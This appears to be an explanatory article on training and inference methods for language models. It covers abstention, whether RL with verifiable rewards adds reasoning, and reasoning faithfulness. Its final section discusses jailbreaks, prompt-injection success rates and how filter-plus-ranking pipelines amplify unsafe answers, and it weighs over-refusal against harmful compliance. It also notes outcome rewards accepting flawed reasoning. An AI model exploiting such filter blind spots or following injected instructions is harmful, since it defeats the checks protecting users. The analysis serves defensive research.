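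The check still lets some errors through, because two matching answers can both be wrong. GPT-5 was right on about 75 percent of the questions it still answered, and Gemini 3 Pro on about 87 percent, so even the best of these systems would fall short of a 90 percent confidence target.

The researchers also tested whether the models would follow a stated target without the check. The prompt explained how much credit an abstention would earn, and the models declined more often when the credit was higher. With a 50 percent target, stating the target raised GPT-5's score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, from 0.05 to 0.18, and adding the check raised it to 0.30. With targets of 75 and 90 percent, all four models still answered too often without the check. Their scores were negative, so they would have done better by declining every question.

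### Training a model to decline

Reinforcement learning can apply the penalty during training, so that the model abstains on its first attempt when it is unsure. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the usual reward, which resembles Kalai and colleagues' scoring but has a fixed penalty, $\lambda$, for every wrong answer. The TruthRL method uses $\lambda = 1$, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50 percent.

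*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

A fixed penalty gives the model a single threshold for answering, although a pub quiz and a question about a drug dose need different ones. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each value of $\lambda$. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* instead trains a model to follow stated confidence targets, and reports fine-grained control over the target, competitive calibration and largely unchanged general abilities. Such a model needs no second sample or separate judge to decide whether to answer, but it still has to estimate its own chance of being right. If it assigns high confidence to a misconception,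 it will answer even when the target is high.

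## Reasoning errors: what reinforcement learning adds to a base model

A mathematics problem usually contains all the information needed to solve it, unlike a question about a stranger's birthday. A model that gets the problem wrong may still write a correct solution on another attempt. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) greatly improves first attempts at such problems. It might do this by teaching the model solutions that it practically never produced before, or by making solutions that it already produced more likely. Search can replace training only in the second case, and only if it can identify the correct solution.

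### When pass@k curves cross

Pass@k at large k helps separate the two possibilities, because a model given enough attempts will find a solution that is merely rare. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 5 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent. After training, it solves A in 90 percent of attempts and never solves B. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 3.5 to 45 percent, but the trained model's pass@k can't exceed 50 percent at any k. The base model's pass@k is higher from 21 attempts onward, and with 256 attempts the base model almost always solves both problems.

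*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR at different values of k, the number of samples per problem. The mathematics tests covered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six benchmarks, with k up to 128 on the easier sets and 1,024 on the hardest. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Tests on programming and on mathematics with images gave a similar pattern.

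Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and tested it at several stages. The table gives percentages for the training problems and for 821 other Omni-MATH problems.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
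| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On problems outside the training set, the first 150 steps produced more than four-fifths of the gain in single-attempt accuracy and reduced coverage by less than a point. Most of the loss of coverage came later, when only accuracy on the training problems was still rising quickly.

The original models could also solve most of the problems that the trained models solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one block of programming problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the original had missed.

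Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't produce new reasoning and often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. The evidence is strong that it raises single-attempt accuracy much more than coverage, but the narrowing is less consistent. When they compared six training algorithms, the trained models solved between 67.0 and 69.7 percent of held-out Omni-MATH problems at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256), against 69.1 percent for the base model. On MATH-500, all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model.

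The base model may also benefit more from lucky guesses at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a model whose wrong answers vary more is more likely to reach the right one by chance. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the 12 AIME 2024 problems that Qwen2.5-7B could occasionally guess without reasoning. The curves for the remaining 18 followed a similar pattern.

### How training narrows a policy

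Many RLVR systems use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem. If attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards for that problem.

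If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ attempts contains both right and wrong answers is $1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$. For groups of eight, that chance is 99 percent when the model solves the problem half the time, but 15 percent when it succeeds once in fifty attempts. The model therefore learns most from problems it already solves fairly often. Those updates change weights that the model also uses for other problems, and can make a rare solution to a harder problem even rarer.

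Raising the temperature doesn't fully restore the lost variety. Yue and colleagues raised it until the trained model's next-token probabilities were as spread out as the base model's. Its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

### Sharpening without training

If RLVR mainly makes likely solutions likelier, a sampling method might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with power sampling, which aims to draw whole answers from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution:

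$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 4$, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature to $1/\alpha$ differs from power sampling because it sharpens each token's probabilities separately. Suppose one opening leads to a single possible answer with a probability of 40 percent, and another leads to three possible answers with probabilities of 20 percent each. At a temperature of 1/4, the model picks the first opening only 16 percent of the time, because the second has the larger total probability. Power sampling with $\alpha = 4$ picks the first opening 84 percent of the time, because it leads to the most likely complete answer.

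Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution with a standard statistical method called Metropolis–Hastings. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version. It repeats this ten times before adding the next block. If the rewrites came from the model at its normal temperature, the probability of accepting a new version $y'$ in place of $y$ would be

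$$\min\left\{1,\ \left(\frac{p(y' \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha - 1}\right\}$$

A more likely rewrite would always replace the old version, and one half as likely would replace it one time in eight. Karan and Du mostly draw the rewrites at a temperature of 1/4 and adjust the replacement rule to match.

The table compares the method with GRPO models trained on MATH problems. Each score is the percentage of problems solved with one final answer. HumanEval tests programming and GPQA tests science.

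| Model and method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
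| Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming. It also kept the base model's coverage at large k, while the GRPO model's coverage levelled off. But for Qwen, about three-quarters of the gain on MATH-500 came from lowering the temperature, which adds almost no computation. The 60-point lead on HumanEval for Phi reflects the training as much as the sampling, because GRPO made that model worse at programming.

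On MATH-500, power sampling generated almost nine times as many tokens as an ordinary answer. The total grows with the square of the answer's length, so with the same settings a 6,500-token answer would need about 85 times as many tokens as an ordinary answer of the same length. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports that a version that extends many partial answers in parallel is 7 to 40 times faster at comparable accuracy.

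Power sampling needs no separate verifier because it scores solutions by the model's own probabilities, so it also inherits the model's systematic errors. If a correct solution is three times as likely as the only wrong one, $\alpha = 4$ raises its probability from 75 to 99 percent, but if the wrong solution is three times as likely, the correct one's probability falls from 25 to about 1 percent. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the best $\alpha$ varies by question, depending on how the model scores right answers relative to wrong ones.

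The gains may not come from the sharpened distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that existing samplers don't reach that distribution with a realistic amount of computation. In one run of the parallel method, 64 partial answers soon became near-copies, and the final set shared only six distinct beginnings. A simple search recovered most of the benefit by periodically keeping the most probable partial answers and duplicating them. Talwar and colleagues then fine-tuned models to match the sharpened distribution much more closely, but the gains over low-temperature sampling were noisy and appeared only for some models and tasks.

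### Borrowing a few of the trained model's tokens

Zhang and colleagues tested power sampling on harder problems, alongside their experiments with Qwen3-4B-Base and its RLVR-trained version. They trained the model with GRPO on about 17,000 problems, after removing duplicates of the AIME 2022 and 2023 questions. The main test included 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

On MATH-500, power sampling raised the base model's accuracy from 71.1 to 73.5 percent, while training raised it to 84.4. On AIME, power sampling brought no consistent gain. Accuracy fell from 10.0 to 9.6 percent on the 2024 problems and rose from 9.6 to 13.8 percent on the 2025 problems, where greedy decoding reached 13.3 percent using far less computation. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, power sampling did worse than both ordinary sampling and greedy decoding on both years' problems. It also nearly doubled the share of AIME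 responses that ended in repetition or without a final answer.

Zhang and colleagues' results may differ from Karan and Du's because training had different effects. In Karan and Du's MATH-500 experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO lengthened the average answer only from 600 to 671 tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' AIME experiment, training doubled the length and changed how the model checked its work. Sharpening can favour a good short solution that is already common, but it has no particular tendency to produce a rare, long solution that corrects itself.

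The token-swapping method, which combines the two models, came much closer to the trained model. The table compares its percentage scores on the 120 AIME problems with those of the other methods.

| Method | One attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00 | 30.00 |
| Base model, power sampling at selected positions | 9.84 | 24.17 |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23 | 35.00 |
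| Same opening, base model's top token wherever the two disagree | 14.74 | 36.67 |
| Hybrid: trained model's top token wherever the two disagree | 18.44 | 43.33 |
| Trained model | 19.32 | 40.00 |

The hybrid took about 4 percent of its tokens from the trained model and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain in single-attempt accuracy, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 77 to 109 percent. The forced opening recovered 35 percent. The fourth row is a test of whether the benefit comes simply from choosing the most likely token at uncertain points instead of sampling. That explains only a small part of the benefit, so the trained model's particular choices matter.

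Zhang and colleagues could predict fairly well where those choices would fall without consulting the trained model. Their classifier used only the base model's confidence and the position in the text, and it identified the places where training changed the next-token probabilities most with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, likewise observe that the sharpened distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a few clusters of uncertain tokens, and they concentrate the search there. But when Zhang and colleagues restricted power sampling to the positions their classifier selected, AIME accuracy didn't improve. The base model's uncertainty at a position doesn't indicate which token to choose there.

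Using fixed rules to insert words that the trained model often uses into the base model's output made accuracy worse than leaving the output alone. One rule forced "Wait" whenever the base model was about to start a new heading after a formula, and accuracy fell to 4.5 percent.

### Why search can miss a small change

Two policies can be very different even when only 4 percent of their tokens differ, because each borrowed token changes what the base model writes next. The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, about 250 of them borrowed. Many were unimportant. In 38 successful answers that Zhang and colleagues examined, three-quarters of the replacements only changed ordinary words, often by paraphrasing.

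Suppose that only ten of the 250 choices matter, and that the base model makes each one correctly 20 percent of the time. It would make all ten correctly about once in 10 million attempts, and would need about 29 million samples for a 95 percent chance of at least one such answer. With a process verifier that recognised each correct choice immediately, it would need only about 50 tries at individual choices. In the hybrid, the trained model supplies this guidance, so the experiment doesn't show that the base model could have found the same path by itself.

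The same arithmetic weakens one of the arguments that RLVR adds nothing new. Yue and colleagues found that the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, about as low as the base model's own more typical answers. But perplexity averages over all tokens. In a 6,217-token answer, ten tokens with a probability of 20 percent instead of nearly 100 percent make the answer about 10 million times less likely but raise its perplexity by less than 0.3 percent. The comparison also used only two AIME problems.

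However, the base model can reach correct answers by other paths. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 61.6 percent of the AIME problems, and the trained model solved 61.4 percent. Someone who could check answers exactly and had enough computation would therefore have gained almost nothing from the training. Without such a check, the training matters a great deal, because a majority vote over 16 base-model answers was right on 16.7 percent of the problems, which is below the trained model's accuracy on a single attempt.

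At 256 attempts, the hybrid did better than either model, solving 67.5 percent of problems. It led the trained model by 6.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 11.0. Its lead over the base model was about as large, but the confidence interval just included zero. Using the trained model for 92 percent of whole answers and the base model for the rest solved only 61.5 percent, so the benefit came from combining the models within each answer. The trained model's choices can therefore be useful without all of its loss of diversity. Sixteen hybrid answers had 9.7 different openings on average, compared with 3.2 for the trained model and 15.6 for the base model.

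### Training that extends coverage

Since GRPO learns nothing from the rewards when every attempt fails, a developer who wants to extend coverage needs some other way to produce a first success. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, supplied it with a few worked solutions. Their method has three stages, which they repeated three times:

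1. The model attempts each training problem up to 256 times, and the number of attempts before the first success determines the problem's difficulty.
2. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 to 43 problems that the current model solves rarely or not at all, and the model learns to imitate them.
3. GRPO trains the model on a range of problems chosen to include hard ones but also enough that it sometimes solves.

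Cai and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. The curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across all models and benchmarks, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. For Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, pass@256 was 40.0 percent before training, 26.7 after ordinary RLVR and 52.2 after the curriculum. Before training, the models left 538 problems unsolved, counting each model separately. The curriculum models solved 226 of these but failed to solve 38 that the original models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

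Some of these figures should be treated with caution. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the paper counts 86 problems unsolved before training, but its pass@256 scores imply only 53. The starting scores are also surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, solved 15 percent of MATH-500 in one attempt, while the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base solved 71 percent in Zhang and colleagues' tests. If the models often failed to finish or format their answers, part of the gain may come from fixing those failures rather than from new reasoning. Qwen3-8B gained as much coverage from ordinary RLVR as from the curriculum, so narrowing isn't inevitable even without a teacher.

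It is also hard to credit reinforcement learning alone, because the curriculum includes a teacher's solutions. Yue and colleagues found that imitating a stronger model can extend coverage by itself. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the solutions of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, stayed well above its base model throughout the pass@k curve. In the curriculum, the teacher introduces a small amount of new material, and GRPO then trains the model to use it more reliably.

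Cai and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025), a paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues on prolonged reinforcement learning, as evidence that longer and carefully controlled training can extend the range of problems a model solves. Length alone is unlikely to be enough, because coverage kept falling over 450 steps in Yue and colleagues' experiment. The amount of exploration also matters. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32, coverage at large k improved slightly, although the base model still overtook the trained one. They left open whether much larger training runs would change the result.

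### Impossible or merely unseen

A model that fails to solve a problem in 256 attempts may still be able to solve it. By the coverage formula, its chance of success per attempt could be as high as 1.2 percent. Training that raises the chance from 0.1 to 2 percent would usually move a problem from "unsolved" to "solved" at k = 256, but the base model could have reached the same solution with about 3,000 samples.

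Some problems would also switch between unsolved and solved without any training. If a model had a 0.2 percent chance per attempt on each of 100 problems, it would solve about 40 of them in 256 attempts. A second set of 256 attempts by the same model would solve about 24 of the remaining 60. Comparing the trained model with a fresh set of base-model samples would separate this effect from real improvement.

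Zhang and colleagues encountered the same kind of selection effect. They selected eight problems that the hybrid had solved at least once in 16 attempts and that both the base and the trained model had missed. The hybrid's accuracy on these was 9.4 percent in the original attempts but only 3.6 percent when they sampled it 256 times. They therefore don't count the eight as evidence that the hybrid solves problems the trained model can't.

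However, sampling settings can make a solution truly impossible. Yue and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used top-p sampling, keeping only the most likely tokens that together make up 95 percent of the probability. Like top-k sampling, this rules out any solution that needs an excluded token. Removing the cut-off would make that solution possible again without any training.

Without a sampling cut-off, a model has some chance of producing almost any solution, so "unreachable" is only meaningful for a stated budget and settings. By that standard, training can extend what a model reaches. Whether search could have found the same solution depends on how rare it was before training. If it appeared once in 3,000 samples, a developer with an exact checker might prefer to search, but if it appeared once in 10 million, training or better guidance would be the only practical choice.

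### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Pass@k and the usual RLVR reward both depend only on the final answer. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, they found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, they found one for five of the base model's six problems, after setting aside one unclear case, and for four of the trained model's six.

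Even a careful reader can miss an error, as in a Qwen2.5-7B solution to an AIME problem that Yue and colleagues present as correct. The problem describes a town of 900 people, gives the number who own each of four things, and asks how many own all four. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and writes 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then calculates 437 + 2 × 234 and writes 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the difference between them is right and the model reaches the correct answer, 73. An answer checker would accept this solution, so RLVR would make the model more likely to produce it.

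A chain of reasoning can also have little to do with the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this in two ways. The first, causal importance, cuts the reasoning short after each token and checks how much the model's probability for its final answer differs from the probability after the full chain:

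$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the final answer after the first $k$ of $T$ reasoning tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. Each distribution here has two outcomes: the model gives this answer or it doesn't. The score is close to zero if the answer is as likely before the reasoning as after it.

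The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning is complete enough for someone else to follow. The researchers delete the final answer from the chain and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out, once with the original question and once without. Sufficiency is the share of cases where the two answers match.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RLVR on 40 tasks such as geometry, small sudokus and transformations of number grids. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. In the grid task, the trained model's accuracy improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan that omitted the intermediate grids.

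To test whether such reasoning still helped, they trained the model again to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, the reasoning version was about 5 points less accurate on average than the direct one, while on the other tasks it was 18 points more accurate. In the first group, the model probably did the useful computation internally and the written reasoning was a by-product.

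A small amount of imitation training before RLVR largely corrected this. On eight of the worst tasks, the researchers first trained the model on up to 512 explanations written by OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers left out. With all 512, causal importance after RLVR was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, sufficiency was about 0.75 instead of less than 0.1, and accuracy was also higher. Adding either measure to the RLVR reward also improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy, and it required no examples from a stronger model.

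Neither measure tests whether the steps are true. The solution with two cancelling slips could score well on both, since the model may have relied on its sums and another model could follow them to 73. To reject it, a verifier would have to check each addition, as a proof checker checks each step of a formal argument.

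## Safety: harmful requests, injected instructions and learned filters

An acceptable answer to a harmful request is usually easy to produce. A short refusal is often enough, and a system can return a fixed one without sampling the model. It is harder to recognise which requests to refuse and which answers are harmful, and there is no exact checker for either.

Safety also differs from mathematics because someone may be trying to make the system fail. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page, email or other material the model reads while working for someone else. Because attackers choose these inputs, a low failure rate on ordinary prompts may give false reassurance.

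A system that refused every request would never comply with a harmful one, so safety tests also need to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests refused. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95 percent of harmful requests and 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 95 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, and lets five harmful ones through. The filter probably does more harm than good if those five ask for insulting limericks, but if they ask how to culture a pathogen, one of them could matter more than all 999 wrongful refusals.

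### When the attacker takes more samples

Attackers can also try repeatedly, and they need only one success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong prompt injections against Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred.

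If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 99 percent of the time. The reported figure is lower, which suggests that some test cases were much more resistant than others, as Schaeffer and colleagues found with harmful prompts.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5.

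A long run of failed attacks doesn't prove that a system is safe. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, makes this point about a case in which 6,000 injection attempts failed. Even if future attacks were of the same kind, their success rate could be as high as 0.05 percent. A more skilled attacker would use different attacks, and the 6,000 failures are little evidence of whether those would work.

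### Filtering answers and then ranking them

Many developers add a safety model that filters answers before the user sees them. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse what happens when a system combines such a filter with best-of-n:

1. The model writes N answers to the prompt.
2. A safety model scores each answer, and the system discards those below a threshold.
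3. A reward model scores the remaining answers, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. If none remain, it abstains.

Wachi and colleagues use the term safety hacking for cases where the system returns an unsafe answer that passed the filter. This happens when the filter wrongly accepts an unsafe answer, which they call contamination, and the reward model wrongly ranks it first. Ranking can make unsafe answers much more common in the output than among the accepted answers, which they call amplification.

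Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers to a prompt are unsafe, and the filter accepts 5 percent of those and 90 percent of the safe ones. Then 1 percent of all samples are unsafe and accepted, and 72 percent are safe and accepted. A random choice among the accepted answers would be unsafe 1.4 percent of the time, regardless of how many samples the system drew.

If 1 percent of sampled answers are unsafe and the reward model scores them higher than any safe answer, the system returns an unsafe answer whenever at least one of its $N$ samples is unsafe. The probability of this is $1 - 0.99^N$, which is 63 percent for 100 samples and 99 percent for 500.

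Unsafe answers don't have to outscore every safe one for this to happen. Let $\Psi_A(t)$ be the chance that a single sample is safe, passes the filter and scores above $t$, and let $\Psi_B(t)$ be the same chance for an unsafe sample. For any $t$,

$$P(\text{unsafe answer returned}) \ge (1 - \Psi_A(t))^N - (1 - \Psi_A(t) - \Psi_B(t))^N$$

The right-hand side is the chance that at least one accepted unsafe answer scores above $t$ and no accepted safe answer does. If 0.1 percent of samples are safe and score above $t$, and 1 percent are unsafe and score above $t$, then with 100 samples the system returns an unsafe answer at least 57 percent of the time.

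The result therefore depends on which accepted answers get the highest scores. If unsafe answers increasingly dominate the top scores, the chance of returning one approaches 100 percent as the number of samples, N, grows. In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, this chance rose from 2.3 percent with one sample to 99.96 percent with 8,192. When they made the scoring errors on unsafe answers no larger than those on safe ones, the chance fell to zero by 32 samples.

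As with ordinary best-of-n, low average error doesn't prevent this. Wachi and colleagues construct cases in which both models' average errors are as small as one likes, but drawing enough samples still makes an unsafe result almost certain.

### Measuring contamination and amplification

Wachi and colleagues tested the pipeline on 714 harmful prompts from three public benchmarks. For each prompt, they drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, and ranked the rest with the Beaver reward model. They used a separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark to identify unsafe answers. They then repeated the test with another reward model, Skywork, and with another filter, ShieldGemma.

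The table shows the percentage of returned answers that were unsafe, excluding cases where the system abstained. The last two columns split the 256-sample figure by cause, with small rounding differences.

| Filter and reward model | One sample | 256 samples | No safe answer passed the filter | Unsafe answer outranked the safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1 | 13.4 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
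| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1 | 14.8 | 1.0 | 13.8 |

With 256 samples, the filter nearly always accepted at least one safe answer. Most of the remaining failures came from the ranking. Beaver often scored an unsafe answer above all the safe ones, so more samples made the system less safe. With the same answers and filter, Skywork did this less than half as often, and more samples made the system safer.

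The rise with ShieldGemma is weaker evidence, since the two figures have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. More samples also reduced that system's abstentions from 14.2 to 1.3 percent of prompts. If abstentions count as safe, unsafe results rose from roughly 10 percent of prompts to roughly 15 percent.

The HarmBench classifier can make mistakes too, so some apparent failures may be safe answers that it labelled harmful and the filter labelled safe. Such mistakes matter less for the comparison between Beaver and Skywork, which used the same safety labels.

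### Why cautious selection can't repair the filter

A system can limit amplification by not favouring the top-scoring answers too strongly. Let $\kappa$ be the share of accepted answers that are unsafe. The coefficient $C$ measures how far the selection method departs from a random choice among accepted answers. It is 1 for a random choice and increases as the method concentrates on fewer answers. Wachi and colleagues prove that

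$$\left|P(\text{unsafe answer returned}) - \kappa\right| \le \sqrt{(C - 1)\,\kappa(1 - \kappa)}$$

With $\kappa$ at 1.4 percent and $C$ at 2, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most about 13 percent, however many samples the system draws. At $C = 1$, the system chooses at random without using the reward scores, so the chance is exactly 1.4 percent.

Even that may be too high. The rule that Stroebl and colleagues used for faulty programs can be applied here. If an unsafe answer does 99 times as much harm as a safe one does good, the system should return an answer only if it is more than 99 percent likely to be safe. An accepted answer in this example is 98.6 percent likely to be safe, so the system should refuse.

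Caution also reduces the benefit of a good ranking. Wachi and colleagues adapted inference-time pessimism, the cautious method designed by Huang and colleagues, to choose among the accepted answers. With Skywork and 256 samples, it returned unsafe answers 8.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.8 percent for ordinary ranking.

Reducing $\kappa$ requires a better filter or a model that writes fewer unsafe answers. If training cut the model's share of unsafe answers from 20 to 2 percent, the same filter would leave a contamination of 0.1 percent. A stricter threshold may also help, but it would probably reject more safe answers.

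### Why guided search can lose to best-of-n

Guided search can steer a model away from a harmful answer as it writes. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B under a strong jailbreak, with the small safety model Llama Guard 3 1B as the process verifier. With about 90 trillion arithmetic operations per prompt, the jailbreak succeeded about 50 percent of the time against best-of-n, 70 percent against beam search and 80 percent against Monte Carlo tree search.

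Qiu and colleagues blame the computation needed to run the verifier. Best-of-n runs it once per finished answer, but guided search runs it on every candidate continuation. When beam search explored four continuations at each point instead of two, the attack success rate fell from 78 to 56 percent, but the computation increased 2.6 times. Guided search on mathematics problems can also choose the final answer by vote, but voting doesn't work for open-ended replies to harmful requests.

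SAFFRON-1 uses a different kind of verifier, a multifurcation reward model, which scores every possible next token in a single run. Qiu and colleagues trained it on about 4 million scored tokens to imitate Llama Guard. The search excludes tokens missing from this training data because their scores would be unreliable. It also saves computation by reusing work on openings that several candidates share.

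The table shows how often the attack succeeded on two sets of harmful requests, in percent. All the defences had the same computing budget.

| Defence | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 89.7 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5 | 79.4 |
| Beam search | 41.5 | 75.8 |
| Best-of-n | 28.5 | 58.2 |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5 | 40.9 |

On HEx-PHI, widening the SAFFRON-1 search from one candidate to 64 cut the attack success rate from 82.7 to 33.6 percent without changing the policy. The model wrote at most 32 tokens per answer, so the test couldn't detect harmful content that would have appeared later. Both sets contain only harmful requests, so they don't measure over-refusal.

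The new verifier probably also shares some of Llama Guard's blind spots, since it learned from Llama Guard's scores. Wachi and colleagues suggest that repeatedly steering a model towards high scores could amplify a filter's errors more than best-of-n does, though their theory doesn't cover guided search.

Qiu and colleagues note that this kind of defence works only for closed models. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave out the search.

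### Longer reasoning works best with a clear rule

Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to check a request against the rules it should follow. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks they used.

In one task, the prompt told the model to ignore a marked passage and solve the arithmetic problem after it. The attacker controlled the passage and tried to make the model give a wrong answer. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also stopped most attacks that planted instructions in a web page.

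*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, using budget forcing to vary the length of reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With longer reasoning, QwQ-32B's rate of resisting injected instructions rose from about 35 to 75 percent, and its rate of protecting a secret in its prompt rose from about 60 to 80 percent. Refusal rates for harmful requests changed little. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70 percent of them at every length.

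The prompt stated the desired behaviour more clearly in the injection test than in the harmful-request test. The injection prompt included a rule against following any other instructions in the data, so the model could check each instruction against that rule. In the harmful-request test, the model had to judge for itself whether a request was harmful. Wu and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity limits what longer reasoning can do.

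Zaremba and colleagues found the same difference. An automated attacker that could freely rewrite harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning, but many of these successes were debatable. In another test with reworded requests, the automatic grader marked an answer about past methods of academic plagiarism as a failure, although the researchers found nothing illegal in it.

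Zaremba and colleagues compare the problem to a legal system. A judge with more time can apply a clear law more reliably, but can't settle what an incomplete law should have said. To respond safely, a model must separate instructions from other text, have a suitable rule, know that rule and apply it to an unfamiliar case. Their evidence that longer reasoning helps concerns only applying the rule.

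Longer reasoning did help against some jailbreaks. Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 requests that clearly broke OpenAI's policies with 35 known jailbreaks, and scored each model on the worst tenth of its responses to each request. The scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning. In this test, the underlying request stayed the same, so there was less doubt about whether to refuse it.

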